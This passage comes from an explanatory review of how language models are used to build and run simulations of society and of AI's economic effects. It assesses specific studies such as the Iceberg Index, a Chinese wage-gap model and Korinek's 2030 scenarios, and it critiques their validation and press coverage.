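MiroFish, a 2026 tool, shows how easily someone can turn the method into a product. Its developer built it in ten days and advertises it as able to predict anything. A user uploads a document, such as a news report, and asks a question about the future. The program uses a language model to create characters from the document, has them post and reply to each other on simulated social media, and then writes a report that answers the question.

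The simulated social media come from an existing platform, OASIS, on which researchers had already compared agents with people. According to Larooij and Törnberg, when a comment started with a like or a dislike, later agents followed that reaction more strongly than people do. A forecast of public opinion built on such agents will tend to exaggerate how much people conform.

The characters are another weakness. Park and colleagues found that a persona made from a real person's demographic facts predicts that person's opinions about as well as guessing the most common answer does. Characters invented from a news report are based on even less evidence. Adding thousands more characters doesn't help if they all come from the same model and share its errors.

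A tool's claim to predict anything is easy to test. A tester would record its forecasts before the events happen, rerun each one several times with different language models, and compare them with a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing changes. A detailed, readable report can't replace that record. Taillandier and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support precise forecasts from unconstrained language-model agents, whether of an election or of a policy's effect.

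## Can a simulation written by an AI be trusted?

A language model can also write the code for a simulation whose agents follow ordinary rules, which people can read and which take little computing power to run. Whether to trust the result depends on what the modeller asked for. Turning a complete description into code mainly requires accuracy. Inventing the rules from a one-line request also requires knowledge of how people and firms behave. To answer a what-if question, the finished program must respond correctly to a change that the past data don't contain.

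### Turning a complete description into code

In *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?*, Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models the full ODD description of a predator-prey simulation and asked each six times to write it as a Python program. In the simulation, prey eat food that regrows on a grid, predators eat prey, and animals with enough stored energy may reproduce. The researchers could compare the programs with an existing, tested NetLogo version.

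Each new program first had to run for five steps without errors and return its output in the right format. If it did, the researchers ran it 30 times, for 4,000 steps each time, at two parameter settings. Every run produced six series, such as the number of prey at each step. The researchers reduced these series to a few numbers that kept at least 80% of the variation between runs, then tested whether the new program's numbers could have come from the same distribution as the reference program's. A program counted as correct only if it passed this test at both settings.

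| Language model | Correct | Ran, but wrong results | Didn't run properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Nine others, including GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 54 |

The published scores leave out the 17th model. Of the 35 programs that ran properly, 15 gave wrong results, so running properly was poor evidence that a program was correct. An incorrect version of the simulation would still draw charts of rising and falling populations, and few users would notice anything odd.

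Three of the 15 wrong programs, one by DeepSeek-R1 and two by Mistral Large, matched the reference at one setting and failed at the other. They failed at the setting where the animals are more crowded and interact more often, so small mistakes in the rules have more chances to affect the results. Testing a third setting might have revealed mistakes in programs that passed at both.

The cut-off for failure was a lenient 1% significance level. The usual 5% would have failed three more programs, including one of GPT-4.1's six. But chance would produce about two such failures in the 40 comparisons that the correct programs passed, so this doesn't change the conclusion much.

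Some correct programs were too slow to use. At the crowded setting, the NetLogo version took 20 seconds per run and GPT-4.1's programs took 33 to 60 seconds. One of Grok's programs gave correct results but took more than seven and a half hours, too long for a sensitivity analysis.

These results are for the language models available in July 2025, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. Even within the study, GPT-4.1 succeeded every time, while a version of GPT-4o from eight months earlier never did. The test also favoured the models, because the description is unusually complete and has been public since 2015. It may therefore have been in their training data, although the researchers know of no public Python version that the models could have copied.

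Newer tests come from related kinds of work. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents redo the data analysis of 48 social-science papers from the original data and a description of the methods, without access to the original code or results. The agents recovered most of the published results. Some failures were the agents' mistakes, and others came from missing detail in the papers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex tried to reproduce 72 published estimates from one study. The methods section was enough to reach the study's conclusions, but the agents generally needed the original code to match its numbers exactly.

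The closest recent evidence is *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026), which studies simulators of business processes such as handling loan applications. A coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 wrote 16 of these simulators from full specifications. Together they answered nearly 98% of the test questions and got none of those wrong.

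A current language model can probably be relied on to code a fairly simple agent-based model from a complete description, and comparing the result with a reference program will usually show whether it succeeded. But published descriptions are often incomplete. In the rebuilding study by Grimm, Berger and colleagues, eight of 18 lacked key information. *VISA* (2026) cites a finding by Kazieva that the quality and structure of the description significantly affect whether language models succeed in reproducing agent-based models.

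### Inventing the rules

A request for "a simulation of AI's effect on hiring" includes almost no description of the simulation. *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for such requests. A language model asks the user questions and turns the answers into an ODD description. It then graphs which actions trigger which others and writes the code from that graph. Language models also play the agents in the finished simulation.

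One of the team's examples starts from a single sentence about job seekers and employers. When asked for details, the user says job seekers should differ in skills, education, experience and salary expectations. The finished description also gives them a risk attitude, a negotiating style and a lowest acceptable wage. It says that job seekers judge an opening by how well it matches their skills, how attractive it is and what applying costs. But it gives no formula for combining these, so two programmers could use it to simulate quite different labour markets. Downes and colleagues add that descriptions from this system don't record which language model plays the agents, what goes into its prompts or how the program interprets its replies.

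The system checks that every action lies on a path from the start of the simulation to the end. Most of its other checks use a language model to judge whether the graph matches the description and whether the code contains errors. On the 50 scenarios tested, the code scored an average of 4.2 out of 5, where 4 means it needs minor corrections by hand. Most of the errors were in the logic, such as reading the wrong value, and a program with that kind of error can still run normally.

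These checks compare the code with the description and the description with the request, but none compares the rules with evidence about people. For that, Wang and colleagues ran two of the simulations and examined the results. In the first, language-model agents played out Axelrod's model of how culture spreads, and after 100 rounds the 100 agents had formed 35 to 40 cultural regions. The team took this as confirming Axelrod's theory that neighbours grow alike while differences persist overall. But Axelrod ran his model until nothing more could change, whereas neighbours in this simulation were still becoming more alike when it stopped, so the same result could have come from a population on its way to complete uniformity.

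In the second test, they compared simulated rents with Brazilian rents from 2020. The two distributions had similar shapes, but the simulated one had too few rents in the middle. They rescaled both before comparing them, so the test doesn't check whether the level of rents was right, and it covers only one pattern.

The same system can turn a topic into a finished report without human intervention. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade eight of these reports, which received an average overall score of 3.3 out of 5. The report on matching workers to jobs received the lowest mark for usefulness, 2 out of 5.

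*G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) makes much more use of data. A language model proposes the simulation's structure as code, and a separate program then fits the parameters, either by searching for the best values or by neural posterior estimation. The system measures how far the simulated results are from the data, describes the mismatch in words (too many intensive-care patients at weekends, for instance) and asks the language model for a better structure. After a set number of rounds, or when the fit stops improving, it keeps the version with the smallest error.

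They tested this on data from three simulators written by people, for an epidemic, a supply chain and a hospital. The fitting method mattered a great deal for the hospital, where the average error was 5 with neural posterior estimation and 101 with the search for best values. Code that the language model wrote once and nobody fitted had an average error of 102.

In the most interesting test, Holt and colleagues imposed a lockdown by temporarily cutting the infection rate. The epidemic data contained no lockdowns, but G-Sim's epidemic still closely followed the true one. In another test, they searched for the cheapest combination of extra hospital beds and a 20-day lockdown. Using G-Sim's model, they found the right number of beds but chose to start the lockdown on day 15 instead of day 10, the best day, which made the cost 12% higher.

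This success depends on the language model proposing roughly the right mechanism. The true simulator was a variant of the textbook epidemic model, which appears often in language models' training data. For AI's effects on jobs, there is no textbook model and no true simulator to check a proposal against.

Keeping the version with the smallest error is also risky when different model structures can produce the same data (equifinality). Given only the two survey totals in the adoption example, such a system could well choose the model in which 15% of firms ever use AI, since it fits them exactly. Holt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also note that neural posterior estimation gives the uncertainty about parameters within one structure, but not about the structure itself. They suggest that experts review the proposals, and that later versions might keep several structures and average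 over them.

### Language models as assistants

*Beyond Black-Box Agents* (Tang and Törnberg, 2026) proposes that social scientists use language models to help write a simulation's rules rather than to make the agents' decisions. The researcher describes the topic, the kinds of agent and their surroundings. The system proposes variables and decision rules, writes them up, turns them into code and recommends robustness tests. The researcher can change or reject anything along the way, and the system logs every prompt and output.

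To test it, they described Schelling's setting without naming him: two groups on a grid with 25% to 30% of the squares vacant, and people who prefer neighbours like themselves. The system returned this rule, in which a person moves if the score falls below a threshold:

score = α × (share of neighbours who are alike) + (1 − α) × (share of neighbouring squares that are vacant)

Schelling's rule has no second term. The generated program also moves people to a random vacant square, while Schelling moved them to the nearest satisfactory one. Clusters still formed, and Tang and Törnberg conclude that the core mechanism is intact and that the system made a hidden assumption about vacancies explicit.

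That is too generous, because the second term, a preference for empty squares nearby, changes what people want. Suppose the two terms count equally and the threshold is 0.6. Someone whose eight neighbours all belong to their own group, with no vacancy nearby, scores 0.5 and moves away. In Schelling's model, that person would stay. In the generated program, segregation peaked at thresholds of 0.5 to 0.6 and was lowest at very low and very high ones. Tang and Törnberg attribute the fall at high thresholds to constant moving by people who are never satisfied, and the preference for empty squares may be one reason they are never satisfied.

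Yet the mistake is a good argument for their proposal. The rule is one line long, so a reader can find the odd term, delete it and run the model again. If a language model had decided each move, a bias toward vacant squares could have influenced thousands of replies without anyone being able to locate it. Written rules also don't require calls to a language model while the simulation runs, which makes the tens of thousands of runs in a full sensitivity analysis practical.

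A rule can be easy to read and still be wrong about people. Tang and Törnberg's system might simply have recognised Schelling's model, so they also tried a topic with fewer existing models, the "spiral of silence", in which people who feel outnumbered stop voicing their opinions. In the generated model, 80% of the agents are people and 20% are AI accounts that always speak. About 80% of the people in the minority fell silent, and showing everyone more minority posts closed the gap between the two sides. This result is a clearly stated hypothesis about what boosting minority views might do, though Tang and Törnberg call it a meaningful scientific insight. They had told the system that people speak less when they think they are in the minority, and they did not compare the result with any data.

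*Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), a review of 22 studies, warns that language models may suggest mechanisms that sound plausible but lack evidence, and may lead researchers to consider only established models. Most of the studies used language models as agents and only one was mainly about generating code, so by March 2025 researchers had hardly begun to study the use of language models to write simulations.

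### Answering what-if questions

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues found that a simulator can pass every test against past records and still be useless for answering a user's question. In one set of loan records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. A language model wrote a simulator that read each applicant's time from the records but ignored it and always assumed one day. The simulator reproduced every recorded outcome, and the system that built it accepted it with a perfect score. When it was run for an applicant who finished the form in one second, the time it predicted was a full day too late.

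These simulators follow loan applications, prescriptions, factory orders or computing jobs through a sequence of steps, with limited numbers of workers or machines. They don't represent a society. A typical question is when a certain case would finish if one technician were away from 8:00 to 12:00. Because the simulators' rules are known exactly, each question has a right answer, which Abdul-Muumin and colleagues worked out with separate, carefully checked reference programs.

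Claude models wrote 62 programs on three platforms. The researchers used all the programs to answer the same kinds of question, then compared ways of deciding which answers to trust.

| Check | Wrong answers trusted | Questions with a trusted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever the platform accepts | 277 | 90.0% |
| Program must also reproduce the records exactly | 207 | 85.1% |
| As above, plus tests on randomly chosen kinds of input | 205 | 84.9% |
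| Answer must match one that a language model gets by reading the rules | 33 | 66.7% |
| Program must reproduce the records and pass tests aimed at the change | 5 | 80.1% |

The last method, which they call Vouch, never looks at whether the answer is right. It makes small changes of the kind the question asks about and checks relations that must hold in any correct program:

- If another applicant takes an hour longer over the form, that applicant's results must change, and nothing that happened earlier may change. The loan program fails here.
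- If the change concerns a step that never took place, nothing at all may change.
- A worker who is away may not start a task during the absence.
- If a pool gains a worker, nothing may change until the first moment when a task had to wait for someone in that pool.
- If a case disappears, its records must disappear too, and nothing before its arrival may change.

Software engineers call these metamorphic tests and use them when nobody knows the correct output. They work here only because the runs being compared use the same random draws. Many simulators draw all their random numbers from one sequence, so removing one case shifts every later draw, and the runs before and after the change differ for reasons unrelated to it. The researchers therefore attached each draw to a particular case and step, so that any difference between two runs comes from the change.

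Most of the wrong answers, 195 of the 277, concerned changes to the probability that a case takes one route or another. Those probabilities never varied in the records, so reproducing the records couldn't test whether a program used them. Simulations of AI's effects usually have the same problem, because people mostly ask about changes that haven't happened yet, such as a tax on AI or a subsidy for retraining.

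The tests rejected about 7% of the correct answers, partly because one failure blocks later questions about the same kind of change. Nearly all of the improvement came from one of the three platforms, which accounted for 202 of the 207 wrong answers that passed the comparison with records. The tests are much less useful once the rules themselves change. When the researchers added one worker to a pool, 47% of the answers were wrong, every program failed to reproduce the new records, and Vouch accepted none of the answers, which was safe but left the effect of hiring unknown.

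The same tests would work for a simulation of AI adoption with a slider for a subsidy that starts in year three. Moving the slider must not change years one and two, a subsidy of zero must give exactly the baseline, and a large subsidy should change something. If the simulated firms only copy each other, and a language model added the slider without connecting it to their decisions, the program would fail the last test. A modeller can run these tests in minutes without any data.

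These tests only verify the program, though. Connecting the slider would make the program pass, but the modeller still wouldn't know how strongly real firms respond to a subsidy.

### Whether AI-written versions check each other

CovidSim's main result was unlikely to come from a bug, because other groups got the same result with their own code. Asking a language model for six versions and trusting what they agree on would be easier, but it may be a less reliable check.

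Abdul-Muumin and colleagues report a case in which several AI-written programs agreed on a wrong answer. They asked when one loan case would end if 30% of cases took one route at a certain decision and 70% took the other. Six programs, which Claude models had written in separate attempts on the same platform, all answered 47,253 seconds, the figure in the original records. The correct answer was 207,014 seconds. If each program had independently had a one in ten chance of leaving out the new probabilities, all six would have done so about once in a million times. The errors evidently shared a cause, so the six matching answers were little better evidence than one.

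The same Claude models made no such mistakes when working as a coding agent, so the language model wasn't the only cause. Something about the platform probably led them all to make the same mistakes. Changing how the program is written may therefore expose errors better than generating another copy.

The comparison with a language model's own reading of the rules supports this. Claude Haiku worked out each answer from the document and the records, without a program. Trusting only the simulated answers that matched Haiku's cut the number of wrong answers from 277 to 33. After the extra worker joined, nearly half of the questions could still be answered this way, with no errors. Haiku had also written many of the programs, but working through a case by hand leads to different mistakes from writing a general simulator.

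Asking a language model to review the program is a weaker check than targeted tests. When a Haiku judge saw the code, the question and the answer, 1.1% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 0.2% when the tests accepted the same number of answers. Another Haiku judge could run the program, but did so in only 42% of cases. Sonnet, a stronger model, made no errors as a judge, but the sample was too small to distinguish its performance from that of the tests.

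Even the reference answers could contain some of the same errors as the programs, since Claude models helped write both. The researchers reduced this risk by using examples worked by hand and, for two of the four kinds of process, existing simulators, but they say they can't rule it out.

For simulations of society, the larger worry is that language models may share the same wrong assumptions about behaviour. If several models have read the same economics textbooks, they may all simulate firms that adopt AI when it becomes cheap enough, and all leave out managers who wait to see what competitors do. Their forecasts would then agree because the models learned from the same books, whether or not real firms behave that way. Generating more versions of the simulation can't reveal this, but a survey of managers might.

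### The effects of speed

YuLan-OneSim took about six minutes on average to write a program, so one person could produce 20 versions of a labour-market model in two hours. If all 20 are defensible and their forecasts of job losses follow a bell curve with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will typically be about 8.7% and the lowest about 1.3%. Someone could then publish only the most alarming or the most reassuring forecast, with working code and an honest description of that version.

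Modellers could always choose the version of a simulation that gave the result they wanted, but when each version took months to write, they rarely had 20 to choose from. This can also happen without any intention to mislead. A user who sees an implausible chart asks the language model to fix it and stops when the chart looks right. The final version matches the user's expectations because the user kept revising until it did, and a reader sees only that version.

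Publishing every version of the simulation, with its prompts, would let readers see how much the results vary. The logs that Tang and Törnberg's system keeps would be enough if researchers released them. Writing down beforehand which versions to build and what result to report helps even more.

Because AI writes simulations so quickly, modellers can no longer excuse skipping sensitivity analysis by saying that building a single version used up the whole budget. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues spent about $79 on model calls for their entire study, including 101 attempts to build programs and thousands of judgments. A modeller can now write the copying model, the price model and a model with a fixed ceiling on adoption, fit all three to the same data, and check whether they lead to the same recommendation about a subsidy.

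A researcher who uses a language model to write rival versions of a simulation has to specify the mechanisms she wants. Twenty answers to the same request may all be variations on one familiar mechanism, and the spread between them will then understate the uncertainty. Asking for a version in which firms ignore each other, or in which some jobs can never use AI, makes the language model write a mechanism it might not otherwise have proposed.

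## How well supported are existing simulations of AI's effects on society?

Published simulations of AI's effects on society rarely come with rival versions, so readers have to judge each one by its inputs, its results, the tests its makers ran and the claims they made, and then check whether the press claimed more.

### The Iceberg Index

Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Iceberg Index* that AI tools can already perform skills that account for 11.7% of American wage value, a widely reported figure. They used a system that runs on one of the world's fastest supercomputers and represents each of 151 million workers, across 923 occupations and 3,000 counties, as a separate agent.

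The researchers started from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation requires, and a catalogue of more than 13,000 AI tools. They used a language model to judge which skills each tool could perform, then reviewed its judgments. A skill counted as automatable if a suitable tool existed. They gave each occupation a score between 0% and 100% and combined the scores using wages.

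This calculation doesn't need agents, because a table with one row per occupation would give the same national figure. Suppose an economy has 100 clerks who earn $40,000 and 100 carpenters who earn $60,000, and AI tools can perform 30% of the clerks' skills and none of the carpenters'. The exposed wages are 30% of $4 million, or $1.2 million, out of a total of $10 million, so the index is 12%. Simulating every clerk separately gives the same 12%, because the clerks don't affect one another. Chopra and colleagues leave it to future work to simulate how AI adoption spreads, so the size of the simulated population adds nothing to the evidence for the 11.7% figure.

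They describe two tests. In the first, they checked whether workers tend to move between occupations with similar skill profiles, and they report a success rate of 85%. The text defines this rate as the share of common career moves that connect similar occupations, but a chart caption defines it as the share of similar pairs that workers actually move between. The skill profiles and the career moves both come from O*NET, so they are less independent than the researchers suggest. The larger problem is that the test doesn't involve AI, so the result would still be 85% if the researchers had matched every AI tool to the wrong skills.

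The second test compares exposure with how much people in each state use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The researchers sorted the states into three groups by use and again by exposure, and 69% of states fell into the same group both times. That is better than the roughly 37% expected from random sorting, given that the groups appear to contain about 13, 25 and 13 states.

But this test used a narrower index, which covers only computing and technology jobs, or 2.2% of wage value. The wider index ranks the states quite differently, placing South Dakota, North Carolina and Utah above California, although California is among the leading states for Claude use. AI may reach offices in South Dakota later, or the wider index may overstate what the tools can do there, and the test can't distinguish these possibilities.

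Chopra and colleagues also argue that the mismatches make the index a leading indicator of adoption, because exposure exceeded use in 18% of states and fell short of it in only 13%. But if states are sorted by exposure and by use into groups of the same sizes, the two kinds of mismatch must roughly balance, because every state that moves up a group pushes another down. The difference here is about two states. Later data could test the claim properly. If it is right, states with high exposure and low use in 2025 should have started to catch up.

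Chopra and colleagues say the index doesn't predict job losses or the timing of adoption, and they compare it to a map of earthquake zones. They call it an upper bound on exposure in one place but a conservative estimate in another. They argue that policymakers need the index because GDP, income and unemployment each explain less than 5% of its variation between states. That doesn't show the index is accurate, because an index full of errors would be just as unrelated to GDP.

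*MIT report* (Smith, 2025), an article for Fortune, went further with the headline "AI can already replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce". But the index would also be 11.7% if AI could do 11.7% of every person's work. In that case AI could not fully replace any worker, although firms might manage with fewer of them. Smith also wrote that the study counts only work that AI can do at a competitive cost, but the paper doesn't compare the cost of AI with the cost of workers. Later in the article, Smith explains that the index doesn't forecast layoffs and reports that Tennessee, North Carolina and Utah have begun using the platform to plan for changes in their workforces.

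### A wage-gap model of China

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, simulated change over five one-year rounds, using 1,000 agents representing Chinese workers. Every agent has an age, a wage, an occupation (routine, manual, cognitive or managerial) and a low, medium or high exposure to AI. Each year a language model chooses whether an employed agent learns AI skills, changes occupation, stays put or stops working. Written rules then determine the consequences.

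| Rule | Number entered | What the cited source measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wage change after learning AI skills | +21% | How much more workers with AI skills earn |
| Wage change for highly exposed workers who stay in their jobs | −25% | Earnings losses of workers who had lost their jobs |
| Chance that a highly exposed worker moves or leaves | 54% | Share of Chinese jobs that AI could put at risk over the coming decades |
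| Workers laid off each year | 3% | Layoffs in the United States |

In the simulation, a worker who tries to learn AI skills and fails loses 5% of a year's wage. The researchers based this on the general idea that training takes time people could spend earning.

In the main run, the average wage of the top tenth rose from 247,000 to 379,000 yuan, while that of the bottom tenth rose from 47,000 to 50,000. The ratio between them rose from 5.27 to 7.66, and the researchers conclude that AI widens the wage gap.

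Much of this widening follows from the numbers in the table. The 21% is the wage difference between workers with and without AI skills, so a worker should gain it once, but in the simulation workers can gain it every year. The 1,000 agents made 1,673 successful upgrades, so at least 673 were repeats. Five successes multiply a wage by 1.21⁵, or 2.59, and five failures multiply it by 0.95⁵, or 0.77. Two workers who started out identical could therefore end up with one earning more than three times as much as the other.

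This can widen the gap without AI harming anyone. The agents tried to upgrade in 3,289 of 5,000 worker-years, about two-thirds, and about half of the attempts succeeded. If workers tried and succeeded at random at these rates, and nothing else changed their wages, the ratio would rise from 5.27 to about 6.4 or 6.5 in five years, starting from the wages the researchers used. That is roughly half of the reported increase.

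The researchers' own repeated runs support this estimate. They ran four versions of the model 30 times each, and the table gives the average final ratio, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Who decides | With AI shocks | Without AI shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7.31 (0.41) | 6.40 (0.17) |
| Random choice | 5.68 (0.40) | 5.77 (0.35) |

Without any AI shocks, the ratio still rose to 6.40, so a little over half of the widening has another cause. When agents chose at random, the AI shocks made no significant difference. The effect attributed to AI therefore depends on how the language model responds to the prompts. For agents in highly exposed jobs, the prompt includes "Your job is being rapidly replaced by AI." The number of agents in such jobs fell from 180 to 1 in five years. Wording like this can produce behaviour that then looks like a finding of the simulation.

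The difference between 7.31 and 6.40 isn't due to chance, since its standard error over thirty runs is only about 0.08. But this doesn't show that the 25% cut or the 21% gain is right, because all thirty runs use the same values. The researchers separately varied the 21% gain and the chance that an unemployed agent finds work, and in each case took a final ratio above 5.27 as support for their conclusion. The version without AI shocks would also pass that test.

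They also tried other language models, which gave final ratios of 8.78, 9.49 and 9.82, compared with 7.66 for their main model. They consider the result robust because the gap widened every time. But switching language models changed the ratio by up to 2.2 points, while the AI shocks changed it by 0.9.

Hu and colleagues checked the starting state against official statistics, and the proportions came within 5 percentage points and the wages within 5%. But the program had drawn the agents from those same statistics, so this check mainly shows that the sampling worked. A harder test would be to compare the model's wage gap, which grows by about a fifth in five years without AI shocks, with Chinese wage records from the years before chatbots became common.

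The model also has no employers. The number of simulated managers rose from 97 to 139 without any firm needing more managers, and simulated workers got 21% raises that no firm had to pay for.

The researchers then tested a policy that pays 3,000 yuan towards AI training for workers who earn less than 80,000 yuan a year. Attempts to upgrade rose from 3,289 to 3,836, and successes rose from 1,673 to 1,807. The 547 extra attempts brought 134 extra successes, a rate of about 25%. At that rate, an extra attempt changes a worker's wage by an average of 0.25 × 21% − 0.75 × 5%, or about 1.5%. The top-to-bottom ratio fell somewhat, but the Gini coefficient, another measure of inequality, did not clearly fall. Between 93% and 97% of eligible agents took the training each year, and comparing that with records from real training schemes could show whether it is plausible.

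In their introduction, Hu and colleagues describe their results as empirical evidence that AI shocks affect wages unevenly. In their discussion, they describe them much more accurately as "mechanism-based evidence rather than validated forecasts".

### Insurance against AI's mistakes

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, asked whether more firms would use AI if they could insure against its mistakes. In their simulation, a language model makes decisions for 300 firms over 300 days. The firms' losses are based partly on real errors. The researchers had an AI agent carry out 68,058 office tasks, such as updating records and tidying folders, and converted its errors into costs. They ran the market with and without insurance, using the same firms and errors.

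With insurance, an average of 84% of firms used AI at the end of a run, compared with 75% without it. An average of 1.33 firms per run went bankrupt with insurance and 4.33 without it. These averages come from only three pairs of runs, in which insurance raised adoption by 6, 13 and 9 percentage points.

Part of this result is built into the code. The language model gives each firm a readiness score, and the firm can adopt AI only if the score passes a threshold that the program calculates. The formula lowers the threshold when insurance is available. When few of the neighbouring firms that use AI have insurance, it also discounts their influence by up to 20%. For a firm halfway through the run, with 40% of its neighbours using AI and nearly all of those insured, the two terms lower the threshold by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

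This change is small, but it applies to every firm that considers AI. The researchers varied seven other features of the model, such as the price of insurance and the size of losses, and insurance raised adoption in all 14 checks. A run in which insurance pays claims but does not change the threshold would show how much of the nine-point gain comes from the payments.

Some of their tests could hardly have failed. To confirm that firms have limited attention, they tested the hypothesis that firms see all four AI vendors when they choose one. The program never shows a firm more than three, so they rejected the hypothesis in every run. The result verifies a line of code and provides no evidence about real firms. They also found that adoption followed an S-shaped curve, but the copying model and the price model of AI adoption also produce S-shaped curves, from quite different causes.

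In their most useful check, the researchers replaced the language model with written rules for firms' decisions in the insured market. Only 76% of firms adopted AI, and 4.67 went bankrupt per run, slightly more than when the language model made the decisions without insurance. Changing how firms decide therefore mattered about as much as insurance did. The researchers didn't run the rule-based firms without insurance, so we don't know whether insurance would help them.

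Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real insurance could make firms careless, that insurers may delay or dispute claims, and that one faulty AI product could harm many firms at once. They call the work a proof of concept, but write in the abstract that their analysis demonstrates that insurance speeds up adoption.

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, report as a finding an effect that they assumed in their equations. They describe their work as agent-based, but they calculate total output directly from formulas. One formula multiplies output by 1 + 0.07p², where p is the number of AI agents per worker, to represent the benefits of connecting the agents. In the abstract, they report that network effects bring growth "far exceeding the simple sum of individual contributions". With the paper's baseline values, the multiplier adds about 0.3% to output at the start, when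 p is 0.19, and about 0.7% after 20 years, when p is 0.32.

### Checks that could have failed

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* shows that a stylised simulation can be tested more rigorously. It simulates six AI developers competing on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. Over 40 monthly rounds, the developers decide what to improve, while funders, regulators and customers react to the scores. The paper measures the gap between a developer's score and how well its product serves customers. It then examines what happens if evaluators keep the test questions private, which should make it harder to train for the test. The simulated private test also weights skills such as reasoning and coding slightly differently.

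Private tests narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. To check whether this was due to chance, the researchers made the tests private without changing the weights. Each benchmark's gap then widened in 40% to 70% of runs, about as often as expected by chance. With the changed weights, the gap widened on the same three benchmarks in all ten runs.

The researchers also looked for a simpler explanation. Scoring the developers' skills at the end of a run under both sets of weights gave the right direction for all 13 benchmarks. Scoring their starting skills gave the wrong direction for three, so it matters that developers' skills drift during the run towards what the benchmarks reward. Replacing the language model with written rules changed the direction on only one benchmark.

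These tests still don't show that real benchmarks behave this way. The researchers chose what each group of customers needs, and four of the 13 results reverse if they count only the customers who care most about safety. But they label each assumption as calibrated, anchored to evidence or stipulated, and they claim only to have generated hypotheses, which their tests can support.

### Models that state their conditions

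del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021), in *Occupational mobility and automation*, used data for the step that Hu and colleagues left largely to a language model. They built a network of occupations from records of how workers really move between jobs. When automation reduces demand for one occupation, its workers look for work along the links in the network, and some occupations have few links out. The model estimates the change in short-term and long-term unemployment for each occupation under a given automation scenario. The scenario is an input, so the results are conditional on it.

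Their model also reproduces the Beveridge curve, which links unemployment to job vacancies. On its own, this is a weak test, because a model can pass it even if its agents act at random. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated an online marketplace where AI agents bid for work, and 100 random agents produced a Beveridge curve. When jobs are plentiful, fewer workers are idle and more jobs go unfilled, whatever choices the agents make. The random agents also reproduced Okun's law, which links rising unemployment to falling output. Chiu and colleagues treat both results as a basic sanity check and say they aren't trying to simulate a complete labour market. The occupational network is better supported by the job moves used to build it.

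In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which uses a model without individual agents. Its equations cover two groups of workers: those in cognitive occupations, whose tasks AI can take over, and everyone else. The user specifies how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity and how far it replaces workers instead of helping them. The model then calculates growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030.

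| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that use AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment | 0.1 points higher | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, AI makes the economy 32% larger but reduces workers' share of income from 60% to 45%. Workers' total income is therefore about 59% (0.45 × 1.32) of what the whole economy would have produced without AI, almost the same as the 60% they would have earned. Cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, and other workers earn 34% more.

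Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios aren't predictions and attach no probabilities to them. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI, and the median answers led to results close to the substantial scenario. The survey shows what people expect and doesn't make that scenario more likely.

A conditional forecast can still be wrong, because it depends on the model's structure as well as on the stated conditions. In this model, the share of spending that goes to task *i* is

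ω_i (c_i / P)^(1−σ)

where ω_i is the task's original share, c_i its cost, P the general price level, and σ how readily buyers switch between tasks when prices change. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a task to a quarter, relative to other prices. At σ = 0.5, the value the researchers chose, spending on that task halves and money moves to other work, much of which people still do. At σ = 1.5 spending on it would double. The researchers acknowledge that published estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1.

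The model also can't produce a recession in which displaced workers spend less and so cause further layoffs. All workers within a group earn the same wage, and the model excludes rapid progress in robotics. Korinek and colleagues list all these omissions near the beginning of the paper.

News coverage was mixed. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gave results for all three scenarios and listed what the model leaves out. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* added in its headline that "the economy gets 32% richer while workers get left behind". The headline omits that some workers' wages rise by a third and that the results hold under one set of assumptions, though the article mentions the assumptions. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* is an interactive version that lets readers enter their own assumptions, which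 makes it harder to mistake a scenario for a forecast.

### Little history and a changing technology

Few data on AI's effects on work could serve as a held-out test. Korinek and colleagues observe that AI use has grown quickly while its effects on the labour market have been muted. This fits their modest scenario, but also the beginning of a much more extreme one. Almost all the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027, so data up to 2026 can hardly distinguish between them, just as two years of data could not separate the adoption models with ceilings of 30% and 100%. According to Axios, Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI is improving and spreading, though other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

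AI also changes while researchers are measuring it. Chopra and colleagues catalogued the AI tools available in 2025, and many of today's systems can do much more. Hu and colleagues keep each occupation's exposure to AI fixed for five years, and the vendors in the insurance simulation sell AI that is equally productive on day 1 and day 300. A model can therefore fit data from one generation of AI and still be wrong about the next.

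### Forecasts that change their target

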